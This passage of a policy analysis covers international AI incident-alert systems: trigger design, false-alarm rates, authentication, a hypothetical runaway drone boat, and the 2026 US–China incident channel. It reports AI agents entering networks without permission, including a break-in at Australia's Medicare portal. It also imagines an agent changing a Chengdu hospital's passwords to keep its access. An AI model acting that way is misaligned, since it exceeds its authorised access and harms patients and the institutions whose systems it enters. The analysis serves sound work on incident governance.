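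The idea has had some support in both China and the United States. Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese army, called in February 2020 for confidence-building measures with the United States that would include military AI, and he also cited the 1972 agreement. According to Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, the charity gave CNAS $100,000 to study whether the proposed agreement was feasible and advised a German fund to give another $100,000 for a workshop to look for weaknesses in the agreement. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* later proposed the agreement again as an example of what states wanting to avoid an accidental war could agree on.

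Other proposals deal with AI that companies build. A 2023 workshop hosted by OpenAI and a Berkeley research lab listed crisis hotlines and incident sharing among six measures for large general-purpose models, and its participants recognised that companies would have to take part in many of them. The next year, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposed reporting dangers before any incident occurs. A developer or outside researcher who found that a model had a dangerous new ability, such as breaking into well-defended networks, would report it to give defenders time to prepare. NIST or a non-governmental body would lead work on a common language for these reports and for deciding which are urgent.

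*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a more extensive domestic scheme. A company would have to make a "national security case" before releasing a frontier system, notify a government agency of incidents, and then let the agency help change its safety and security procedures. By themselves, both schemes would inform only the company's own government, but an alert between states about a company's AI would depend on such reports.

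The most ambitious proposals came in September 2025 from GC REAIM, the commission on military AI that the Dutch government launched. It recommended that an international network of experts keep a repository of military AI incidents, sorted into agreed categories. It separately urged states to negotiate a legally binding AI Incidents Agreement that would include "degrees of transparency" about military AI in peacetime.

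Two newer policy papers make less demanding proposals. Marijan (2025), in *Trust by Design?*, suggests that states use a secure channel to tell each other about AI mishaps with cross-border consequences, and that they submit yearly reports, including near misses, to an international registry. Argüello (2026), in *Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI*, wants every state to have points of contact and agreed procedures for reporting serious incidents, near misses and ambiguous events that another state might misread.

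| Proposal | What would prompt a message | Who would tell whom | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 2021 | Deployment or puzzling behaviour of an autonomous system in a disputed area | One military tells another | Written, but not necessarily binding |
| Berkeley workshop, 2023 | An AI incident, which participants could not define | Governments and companies tell each other | Voluntary |
| IAPS, 2024 | Discovery of a dangerous ability in a model | Developers and researchers tell government and defenders | Recommended practice |
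| GC REAIM, 2025 | Left to negotiation | States tell each other | Binding treaty |
| Marijan, 2025 | A mishap with effects across borders | Affected states tell others | Voluntary |
| Argüello, 2026 | A serious incident, near miss or ambiguous event | States tell each other | Voluntary |

A binding treaty would give a state a right to complain when its rival stayed silent, but it could take many years. Garcia (2025), who was a member of GC REAIM, notes in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* that a UN group has met on autonomous weapons since 2017 without producing a binding agreement. GC REAIM credits the 1972 agreement's success to its focus on a single route to a war that nobody wanted, but the commission's own proposed treaty would cover all states and military AI in general. Two navies could agree on a short alert procedure for uncrewed boats much sooner, and it would be closer to the 1972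 model.

### Transparent and resilient

An alert system between rivals should be transparent to both governments. They should know its rules in advance, log every message and later review the log together. The system could be transparent in this sense even if the public knew only that it existed.

The system should also keep working when someone jams a radio link, forges a message or floods the line with traffic. The hardest condition to meet is surviving a political rupture, such as China's suspension of maritime talks with the United States in 2022. A treaty could forbid either side from closing the channel as punishment. The treaty could also place the channel in a technical office that has no other business with the rival, so that keeping it open would not look like a favour. Neither step can force an official to answer, but both would make a failure to answer harder to explain.

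An alert system can be transparent without losing resilience if its designers follow the engineering practice of publishing how a system works and keeping only its keys secret. A forger who knew what a genuine alert looks like would still need the keys to produce one. If the system depended on a secret format instead, one leak would ruin it.

### Choosing the trigger

*When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a procedure for deciding which incidents qualify. Officials first decide whether to judge an incident alone or as part of a pattern, then rate the harm on a five-level scale. An incident below the threshold can still qualify if countries have to work together to contain it, or if it does irreversible harm beyond the country where it happened. A near miss can justify an alert when it reveals a risk that other developers or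 countries also face and have not dealt with.

The step about patterns would have mattered for the break-in at Australia's Medicare portal, because the break-in and the other incidents that OpenAI's agents caused would together have given much stronger grounds for an alert than the damage to one portal did.

A naval watch officer could not work through such a procedure while a drone approached a foreign ship, and would need a rule with specific numbers. For example, two navies could agree to send an alert whenever an uncrewed vessel has been out of its operators' control for two minutes within ten nautical miles of the other side's ships. These figures are arbitrary, but both sides could check afterwards whether the sender had followed them. A trigger such as "a serious AI malfunction" could be disputed in every case.

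Even a clear trigger will produce false alarms, and dangerous events are so rare that false alarms can outnumber them. Suppose a country's military AI systems behave oddly 1,000 times a year, and two of these anomalies are dangerous to a rival. Suppose also that a trigger catches 95% of the dangerous anomalies, or 1.9 a year on average, but responds to 1% of the 998 harmless ones, or about 10. The rival would receive about 12 alerts a year, and only 16% of them would be real. If the trigger responded to 0.1% of the harmless anomalies instead, the rival would receive about three alerts a year, and 66% of them would be real.

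A stricter trigger usually also misses more of the dangerous events, so the last row of the table uses an assumed detection rate of only 60%.

| Dangerous anomalies caught | Harmless anomalies that cause an alert | Real alerts a year | False alerts a year | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 1.9 | 10.0 | 16% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 1.9 | 1.0 | 66% |
| 60% | 0.1% | 1.2 | 1.0 | 55% |

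Moving from the first row to the last would spare the rival about nine false alarms a year, but the system would miss an additional 0.7 dangerous events. The change is worthwhile only if one missed danger does less damage than about 13 false alarms, which is probably not the case between nuclear-armed states if the false alarms are only a nuisance. Telling a rival that one's own boat has lost its radio link does the rival very little harm if the link comes back, but a warning that an AI system may be attacking the rival's power grid could itself set off a crisis, so it needs a stricter trigger.

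A quick human check can increase the share of alerts that are real without raising the threshold for all alerts. If an officer reviews each of the 12 potential alerts and discards nine in ten of the false ones while keeping all the real ones, that share rises from 16% to 66%. The check adds a few minutes' delay.

These numbers would also change as armed forces use more AI. With 10,000 anomalies a year and still only two dangerous ones, the 1% trigger would produce about 100 false alerts, and only about 2% of all alerts would be real. Two governments would therefore have to revisit the trigger regularly, using their own records of how many alerts turned out to be real.

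### Who sends the alert and what it contains

A warning about a military system should come from the operations centre that controls it, because the people there know of a problem first. They also need permission to send the warning without asking a minister. The safest way to arrange this is to agree on the wording beforehand, so that the officer fills in a form instead of writing a diplomatic note.

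The officer can report only what the system records, and without logs or alerts a navy might learn of its own drone's behaviour from the rival's protest. GC REAIM recommends that militaries record malfunctions and odd behaviour as they happen and keep logs of software versions, system outputs and times when a human stepped in. It also recommends that an AI system alert its operators when it meets an unexpected situation that could threaten the lives of protected people, such as civilians.

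Many states will buy military AI from foreign companies, which makes it harder to decide who sends the alert. Argüello advises governments to settle, before signing a contract, who reports an incident, who investigates it and who can switch the system off. If a supplier can update a drone remotely, the navy that operates it may not know why it changed course. The navy should still send the alert, since the rival will hold it responsible, but the contract should require the supplier to answer the navy's questions at once.

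The first message should say what happened, where and when, whether it is still going on, and what the sender wants the other side to do. The sender can explain the cause later, as it can under the nuclear accident convention. A fixed form in both languages would help with translation. Marijan suggests that states write a joint glossary of AI terms. Even a short one would be useful, since a word like "autonomous" can describe anything from an autopilot to a weapon that picks its own targets.

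The receiver then has to check that the message is genuine, and digital signatures are a standard way to do this. Each centre signs its messages with a secret key, in effect a very long number. The other centre uses a matching public key to check that the signature is real and that nobody has altered the text. The public key cannot be used to sign messages. Officials would exchange the public keys in person when they set up the system. Each message also needs a serial number and a time, or an intruder could record a real alert and send it again during a later crisis. Signed text is safer than a telephone call for this purpose, since AI can now imitate a voice.

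A digital signature proves who sent a message, but not that the message is true. It also fails if a spy steals the secret key. A second check on a separate line, with a code word that changes daily, would guard against misuse of a stolen key and take less than a minute.

### Keeping the route open

An alert should travel by at least two routes that do not share a cable, a satellite or a building. The Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank, has designed a system called CATALINK that shows how this might work. CATALINK is for nuclear crises, when ordinary lines may be down or distrusted. The user types a short message on a simple device, which encrypts it. A separate network of relay points then passes the message along whatever links still work, using many radio frequencies, so that an attacker would have to block all of them at once.

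The design is open, so each government's engineers could inspect it for hidden weaknesses. Neither the United States nor China would put a device from the other in its command centre if it couldn't inspect it. The device also only sends short texts, which gives an intruder fewer ways in than a computer with a browser and a camera. Each government would still have to check that its device matched the published design, perhaps by building its own.

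CATALINK addresses jamming and forgery much better than it addresses the other threats to an alert system. It cannot stop a government from ignoring a message. It is also a hotline for leaders and their advisers, while most AI alerts would concern events that don't need a leader's attention. The same technology could connect two naval operations centres, but the risk of overload would be greater. In a war fought with thousands of drones, or if a faulty program sent an alert every second, staff could miss an urgent message among the others. The system would need a few levels of urgency and a limit on how many messages either side could mark as most urgent.

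### Recipient, reply and review

Alerts should go to a duty desk that can reach the ship, base or network concerned within minutes. The desk should reply in two parts. Its equipment would confirm receipt at once, and a person would then confirm that the captain or network manager had read the message. This would let the sender notice if the other government had failed to pass a warning on internally, as happened with Norway's in 1995. If the second confirmation did not come within five minutes, the sender would try the other route.

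Replying to an alert should not commit the receiver to believing its explanation. An officer who thinks a reply means accepting an excuse might wait for instructions before answering, which may be one reason the calls to Beijing went unanswered. A standard reply could confirm only that the captain has received the message and what the ship will do next.

Some weeks later, officers from both sides should meet to compare logs, as the American and Soviet navies did once a year. They would count how many alerts were real, check how long each took to arrive, and then adjust what triggers an alert. The cases, with names and secret details removed, could also go into the kind of repository that GC REAIM proposes. They would be more useful there than press reports because each would include a time and an official description of what happened.

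### An uncrewed boat near a rival's destroyer

In a hypothetical case, a 12-metre uncrewed patrol boat loses contact with its operators at 14.05 and turns towards a rival's destroyer nine nautical miles away. At 18 knots, it will reach the destroyer in half an hour. Ukraine has sunk Russian warships with explosive drone boats, so the destroyer's captain has good reason to expect an attack and fire early. The patrol boat's navy has until about 14.30 to convince the captain that this is not an attack.

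Under the trigger suggested above, the operators would start an alert at 14.07. Three minutes later they could send this:

> This is an urgent message, our first about this event, sent at 14.10 UTC. One of our uncrewed boats has not responded to its operators since 14.05. It is grey, 12 metres long and marked U-17. At 14.09 it was 8 nautical miles west of your destroyer, heading east at 18 knots. We did not order it to approach you. Its only weapon is a machine gun. We cannot confirm that the gun is safe. We do not yet know the cause and are trying to stop the boat. Our crewed ships will keep their distance. If the boat comes within 1 nautical mile of your destroyer, you may disable it, and we will not treat that as an attack. Please confirm that your captain has read this. We will write again by 14.20.

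The message leaves out the boat's mission, the range of its sensors, the name of its software, the radio frequency that carries the stop command and any guess about the cause. The operators may suspect that the destroyer jammed the boat, but an accusation would turn the warning into a protest, and they can raise the suspicion at the later review. They have to mention the gun, because if the captain found out about it only when the boat came close, the rest of the message would look like a trick.

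It is harder to decide whether to mention that 30 other boats run the same software. A rival would want to know this, both for its own safety and for military advantage. If none of the other boats is near the rival's ships, the first message can omit them, but the navy should recall them and then tell the rival it has done so.

The permission to disable the boat is the most valuable sentence, but it is also the one a government would like least, because the rival could stop the boat, tow it away and take it apart. This fear is realistic, since a Chinese navy crew seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea in December 2016 and kept it for several days. A government could reduce the risk by designing boats that erase their software after losing contact for long enough. It could also omit the permission, but then the rival's captain would not know whether shooting at the runaway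 boat might start a war.

Under the international collision rules, a ship that cannot manoeuvre properly shows two red lights, one above the other, or two black balls by day. An uncrewed boat that lost contact with its operators could switch on these lights automatically to warn other ships. Horowitz and Scharre suggest similar markings to show how autonomous a system is, but they warn that a signal that others trust and misunderstand could be at least as dangerous as no signal. They add that even operators have sometimes misunderstood their own automated systems. The red lights have the advantage that sailors already know them.

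At 14.20 the second message might report that the boat is still moving, and at 14.26 a third might report that it has stopped. If the boat hit the destroyer instead, the first message would still show that the navy had admitted the fault 25 minutes before anyone was hurt, and the captain would have had time to move out of the way.

### Weaknesses, fakes and excuses

A rival that receives an alert learns that a system has failed, and may learn how to make it fail again. It could also jam uncrewed boats and time the alerts to measure how quickly the operators notice. In the case above, though, the destroyer's crew can already see a boat behaving strangely, so the alert reveals little beyond the fact that the behavior was unintended. A short alert that omits the cause also gives an attacker little to exploit.

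This reply is weaker when the rival has not noticed the incident. If an army's AI agent strayed into a foreign network during a secret operation, an alert would reveal the intrusion and possibly the operation. A government is unlikely to send one unless the damage could become much worse than the embarrassment. A realistic agreement would therefore cover physical systems and private companies' AI agents first, and the parties should expect it to produce few admissions of espionage.

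Forgery by outsiders is easier to deal with. A terrorist group or a third state might try to cause a panic with a false alert, but it would need a stolen key and access to a second line. Officers who receive an alert should also avoid irreversible steps based on the message alone. A false alert would then only alarm some officers briefly, which is tolerable if it does not happen often.

Lying by the sender is a harder problem, since no signature can detect it. A state could attack a rival's ship with a drone and then claim that "it was the AI". According to Lawfare, this is tempting because relations between adversaries depend on telling accidents from deliberate escalation, and lying is easier when a technology gives little evidence of how its owner plans to use it. An agreement on alerts might make the lie more respectable by giving it an official form.

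However, a state can already blame its software without any agreement, and an alert procedure would make that excuse easier to test. The claim would have to arrive before the collision and include details that the other side could check, such as the boat's course and the position of the crewed ships. An attacker who gave the target 25 minutes' notice and permission to shoot would lose the advantage of surprise. A state that claimed an accident without having sent an alert would have to explain why it had not sent one. The procedure should also state that the sender of an alert must still pay for any damage, which would reduce the incentive to send a false one.

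Logs can help expose a lie later. The operations centre could attach a digital fingerprint of the boat's logs to its alert while keeping the logs themselves secret. The fingerprint is a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the logs. At the review, the centre could show the relevant part of the logs to the other side or to a neutral expert, who would check it against the fingerprint. A match would prove that nobody had changed the logs after the alert, but a state that had prepared false logs in advance would still pass the check.

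A very determined state could also send several honest alerts to build trust and then use a false one to cover an attack. The receiver's best protection is to keep watching the boat regardless of the alert. An alert should give the captain a reason to wait while waiting is safe, but it should never require the captain to let an armed boat come alongside.

### Alerts at machine speed

Sceptics also object that software can start and finish a fight before anyone can send a message. In the discussion *AI and the Role of Confidence Building Measures*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner described the pressure on militaries to act at machine speed because their adversaries might. She thought this especially worrying in a crisis, since nobody has agreed what counts as escalation when autonomous systems are involved. Garcia fears that leaders facing a nuclear-armed rival may feel compelled to approve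 a response before they understand what is happening.

The objection is right about the first exchange of fire. If two swarms of drones shoot at each other within a second, no alert between humans will prevent it, and states have to rely on what they agreed beforehand. Horowitz and Scharre discuss areas that autonomous systems would have to avoid, and a rule that such systems fire only if fired upon. If both sides keep that rule, neither starts shooting. But a sensor that mistakes a flash of sunlight for gunfire could still set off both swarms, with each registering the other as having fired first.

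An alert would become useful a minute later, when commanders were deciding whether to send more drones, strike the base the first ones came from, or stop. Those decisions still take people some time, and a message saying that one side had ordered its drones to withdraw could affect them. An alert would not help if governments also handed these decisions to machines, because it works by giving people time to decide.

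Many AI incidents also unfold much more slowly than a drone fight. In OpenAI's cases in 2026, people caused most of the delay, and better procedures could have shortened it by weeks.

Machines could send some alerts themselves. A drone that has lost its link could broadcast this within a second, as the boat did with its red lights. The danger is that the receiver's machines might act on such messages without a human check. A false alarm could then set off a response just as quickly, and the error rates calculated above suggest that most automatic alerts would be false. A sensible rule would let software send a warning and move a ship out of the way, but leave any use of force to a person.

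The states that most need this restraint may be the least willing to accept it. Horowitz (2026) argues that nuclear-armed states that doubt their weapons would survive a first strike are more likely to adopt AI in ways that risk escalation at machine speed. Such a government wants to respond as fast as possible, and a rival's request to wait could look like part of the attack. An alert system would help this government more if the rival also kept its drones and AI agents well away from the government's nuclear forces.

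## The US–China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Two months later, neither government had published what counts as an incident, which office would report one or how quickly it would have to.

### Unofficial and official talks since 2019

American and Chinese experts discussed military AI well before their governments did. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have led an unofficial dialogue on AI in national security for seven years. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), a participant named Edelman says the dialogue rests on mutual interest rather than mutual trust, and that the political relationship between the two countries constantly hinders it. Because such meetings commit no one, experts can use them to try out ideas, but the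 meetings cannot oblige an official to answer a call.

The two governments decided in November 2023 to hold formal talks on AI, and their delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the US sent technical experts led by a White House official and a State Department official, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says the delegations differed because China treated the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had treated climate talks, while the US treated them as a specialised matter of security and technology.

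Later in 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the American administration changed. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to how the talks were staffed. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers went more than two years without official talks on AI.

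President Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to restart the AI talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. By July, Reuters had learned that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected the first meeting to settle only basic terms, such as the definition of a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

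Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, proposed a permanent forum that would borrow from the two countries' military maritime talks. They argue that Washington and Beijing can sustain it if it meets regularly, has a narrow scope and is useful to both. The maritime talks are an awkward model, since they did nothing to resolve the 2001 aircraft collision and China suspended them in 2022, though they resumed in 2024. That record gives more reason to hope that an AI forum could recover from a political quarrel than that it would work during one.

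Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September to discuss trade and AI. TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026) reports that Bessent's proposal for a notification system came out of that weekend's talks. Experts cited by The Straits Times thought the two countries could cooperate on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, even while they accused each other of stealing AI technology.

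### Two texts and two names for the technology

The White House published its account of the agreement on 25 September, at the end of Xi's state visit, and the Chinese government published its own the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
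| Dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
| Purpose of the dialogue | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |

The texts describe the channel in almost identical terms, each in a single sentence. Both governments had agreed to create it, and neither claimed that it was working.

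Trump calls the whole field "super intelligence" (SI) because he dislikes the word "artificial". The White House wrote that both leaders had agreed to use his term for "the applicable emerging technologies", according to the text in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied the agreement. It said it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports, and kept writing "AI".

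The two names could matter when someone must decide whether to send an alert. Most researchers use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human. By that definition, the channel would not cover the chatbot whose mistake nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. The White House probably did not intend anything so narrow, but it has not said which technologies are "applicable". An American official who did not want to send an alert could argue that an old or simple model was not SI, while Chinese officials, relying on their own text, expected one. The governments could avoid this problem without agreeing on a name if they defined an incident by what the software did.

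### What happened in November

On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported that the two countries were developing the channel and planned to exchange ways of testing advanced models. The report was based on a speech Bessent gave to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York on 10 November. The Treasury released the prepared text, and The Straits Times carried a Reuters story on the speech, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

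The news was therefore one government's description of the September plan, and the two sides had signed nothing new. Bessent added that he expected the governments to compare methods for testing models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. The channel would let either country promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its own models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). He gave no start date.

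China had not publicly given this much detail. *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), a report on the same dinner by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, mentions the new dialogue but not the alert channel. The omission may mean nothing, because a short report on a gala dinner can leave out a great deal. But without a matching Chinese account, "serious", "promptly" and "its own models" remain American descriptions of terms that both sides would have to follow.

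The next round of talks was due that month, and VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, expected it around the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Trump and Xi met there for about an hour on 19 November. The same day, Trump told the summit that the United States opposed any global regulation that could control or hold back AI, as Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reports.

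A day later he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, notes that nobody had explained what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump said the leaders had talked about superintelligence without defining it.

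The most specific result concerned weapons. Bessent told CNBC that the presidents wanted a person to take part in every military decision made with SI, and did not want SI to carry out major military actions on its own. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also reports Xinhua's version, in which Xi called for the two countries to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control. If Bessent's account is right, the pledge goes well beyond the one made in Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Xinhua's version, as quoted, does not mention military decisions, and "major" is vague. A navy might not count an automated ship's gun shooting down a single drone as a major action.

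As of 21 November, no public report described a separate meeting of the AI dialogue. Officials may have met privately, or the governments may count the leaders' hour together as the promised exchange. The trade board that the leaders created had made more visible progress. China's commerce ministry announced that the board had held its first meeting by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in December.

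### What the governments have and have not settled

| Question | Public position on 21 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Will there be a channel? | Both governments agreed to create one, with no start date |
| What is an incident? | No definition; "SI" in one text, "AI" in the other |
| How bad must it be? | "Serious", according to Bessent; no threshold |
| Who sends the alert? | The country whose model is involved, according to Bessent; no named office |
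| How soon? | "Promptly", according to Bessent; no number of hours or days |
| Is there a duty to send it? | None published |
| Does the channel cover military systems? | Neither text mentions them |
| How do companies report to it? | No published procedure |
| What must the receiver do? | Nothing published |

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found most of the same gaps two days before the Shenzhen meeting. The governments may have closed some of them in private. A channel can work even if an office's telephone number is not public, but the companies that would have to supply the information need to know whom to call.

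Even the sender of an alert is less clear than the table suggests. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. If criminals in a third country used a Chinese open-weight model to attack an American power company, the developer might not know who was running it, and Beijing might hear of the attack from Washington. Brookings lists the treatment of open-source models among the issues the dialogue still has to address.

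Bessent and He, who discussed the alert system in September, also handle trade. Their rank probably helped them get an agreement, but a channel run from their offices would be easy to suspend in a trade dispute. The present trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027, and Washington tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips shortly before the Shenzhen meeting. A technical office would be less exposed to such disputes. Triolo told VOA that the work would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in the countries' existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies.

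Neither government can share incidents it does not know about, and *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, treats this as the more urgent problem. According to the commentary, no American federal law requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, and bills that would do so have stalled in Congress. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September commits them to finding and fixing safety problems, but does not require them to notify a regulator or set any deadlines. Trump's Super Intelligence Force is working on ways for companies to report hacks and other incidents to the government, but it is not a regulator.

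Delo reports that the main American office for testing AI, in the Commerce Department, has an annual budget of $15 million. Its British equivalent has almost $90 million, although American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one. If a laboratory reported an incident, the American office might struggle to verify the report before passing it to Beijing.

Chinese officials have more power over companies, but that power is divided among the internet regulator, the industry ministry, the state planning commission, the science ministry and others. China has no central body for AI safety. Some of these agencies lack technical staff, and many of the best experts work at private institutes that cannot demand a company's logs. A Chinese laboratory might therefore report an incident to one ministry while a different ministry runs the channel.

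### What people expect from the channel

Triolo thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent getting into websites or other online systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and says both leaders should hear quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems.

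The US and China would use the channel more often under Triolo's trigger than under Chan's. If the Medicare portal that OpenAI's agent entered in June had been Chinese, Triolo's trigger would have required an alert and Chan's almost certainly would not. OpenAI has had to contact more than 100 organisations about its agents, so a rule covering every intrusion could produce frequent messages about minor events. A rule limited to serious harm would produce very few messages, but each would arrive after the damage.

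Sisson's second category is also harder than her first, because a government has good reason to warn a rival that criminals are using one of its companies' models but no reason to report an attack it ordered itself.

Others doubt that the relationship can support much more than the September agreement. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, formerly of the National Security Council, thinks its limited results may be close to the most the two countries can manage. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown's CSET would be content if each side explained how it sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Sisson did not expect a breakthrough in November either, but thought even a modest agreement could be a basis for later ones.

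McGuire is probably right about anything that involves sharing technology. But most of the missing terms are administrative, and two rivals can exchange contact details and agree on a deadline measured in hours without revealing how any model works. If Bessent's account of the Shenzhen pledge is accurate, at least one further promise was also possible.

Trump has made clear that he does not want to share the American lead in AI with China. Before the September summit he wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), and Reuters reported that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he feared losing that lead. His concern is a stronger objection to Bessent's plan for exchanging test methods than to the alerts. A rival that receives a good test of whether a model can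 break into networks learns what the tester's own models can do and which abilities its engineers worry about. An alert can be useful even if it gives only a time, a place and a statement that the activity has stopped.

Trump also claimed that leaving the technology alone was China's position. Xi, speaking at the White House that week, emphasized keeping AI under human control. Beijing has reason to distrust proposals to slow AI development. McGuire thinks China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, and a joint slowdown could leave it permanently behind, especially while Washington restricts its supply of chips. China does not seem to oppose every limit, though, and may simply prefer to set its own. Delo reports that the government has sent officials to Chinese laboratories to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models.

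The channel does not restrict development, which makes it easier for both governments to accept. But Chinese officials could still worry that if they reported that a Chinese laboratory had lost control of an AI agent, Americans would use the report to argue for tighter chip controls. The two governments could promise not to use alerts in this way, much as Australian agencies face limits on how they may use a company's report of a cyber incident. Such a promise would be hard to enforce, because politicians who had heard about the incident could still act on what they knew.

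Analysts agree more on why a channel is needed. Christopher LaRoche warns in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as summarised by EconoTimes, that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy shares this concern about cyber incidents involving AI.

### An American agent disables a Chinese hospital

Suppose an American laboratory is training an unreleased agent to collect medical statistics. At 2 a.m. on a Saturday in China, Friday morning in California, the agent gets into the network of a hospital in Chengdu. While trying to keep its access, it changes thousands of passwords. Doctors can no longer open patients' records or test results, and the emergency department starts sending ambulances elsewhere.

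The hospital's staff see an intruder using rented servers in Singapore and call the police. They cannot tell that the intruder is an AI agent or that it is American. Chinese security officials might suspect criminals or a foreign intelligence service. Asking the US government whether any American laboratory has lost track of an agent could be the fastest way to find out. OpenAI and Hugging Face worked out what had happened in their shared incident within a day of comparing what they knew. But Bessent described a channel through which a country warns about its own models. The published terms do not specify whether the victim's government may use it to ask a question, or whether the other side would have to answer.

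In California, an engineer notices the traffic at noon and stops the agent. The logs show that it changed passwords on a hospital's network in Chengdu. The September agreement does not provide a contact for the laboratory, and federal law does not require it to report the incident. California's SB 53 could require a report within 24 hours, but not necessarily to anyone in Washington. The engineer could call the hospital directly, but the call would be in English and would arrive before dawn on a Saturday.

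If the laboratory does reach the federal government, someone there has to decide whether the event qualifies. Chan's example suggests that it should, but the published terms contain no threshold. A threshold based on harm would be hard for the sender to apply. The laboratory knows what its agent did to the passwords, but not that ambulances are turning away, so US officials might have to ask China about the damage before deciding whether to send an alert. Triolo's trigger avoids this problem because the laboratory can see from its own logs that its agent entered a network without permission. That is a strong argument for using unauthorised access as the trigger, perhaps limited to hospitals, power companies and other essential services to keep the number of alerts down.

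The next decision is who sends the message. The Treasury led the talks, the Commerce Department tests models, and the Super Intelligence Force is designing the reporting system. The published terms don't specify which of them is responsible, or whether a duty officer could act without a minister's approval. They also set no deadline beyond "promptly". In the hospital case, people could die if the message took six hours instead of one. OpenAI took 29 days to tell Australia what it already knew, and a company or an official could call almost any delay prompt if the facts were complicated enough.

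The published terms also don't specify what the message should contain. The most useful parts would be confirmation that the agent has stopped, the addresses of the Singapore servers and a list of the accounts it changed, which would let the hospital restore access much sooner. None of this reveals much about the model. A description of how the agent got in would help other hospitals close the same gap, but it would also show Chinese intelligence how an unreleased American model breaks into networks. The US government would probably want to withhold that description, at least at first.

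Someone in Beijing then has to receive the message and pass it on to Chengdu. The foreign ministry, the internet regulator and the security services would all have some claim to handle it, and neither government has said which office would be on duty. An email about the Medicare break-in sat unread for almost 36 hours in a country on friendly terms with the United States. If the Chengdu message waited that long, it would reach the hospital on Sunday afternoon or later.

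Chinese officials would still have to decide whether to believe it. Many American laboratories also work for the Pentagon, and if this one had been training the agent under a military contract, Beijing could reasonably ask whether the attack was a test. The terms do not specify whether the channel covers such an agent, whether Chinese investigators could see the logs, who would pay for the damage, or when either government could make the incident public.

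The laboratory might also tell nobody. A few weeks later, Chinese investigators could trace the rented servers to the laboratory, ask about them through the channel and learn that its engineers had known since the first day. US officials might truthfully reply that the laboratory had never told them. Chinese officials would have little reason to accept that answer, because the US government had promised to warn them.
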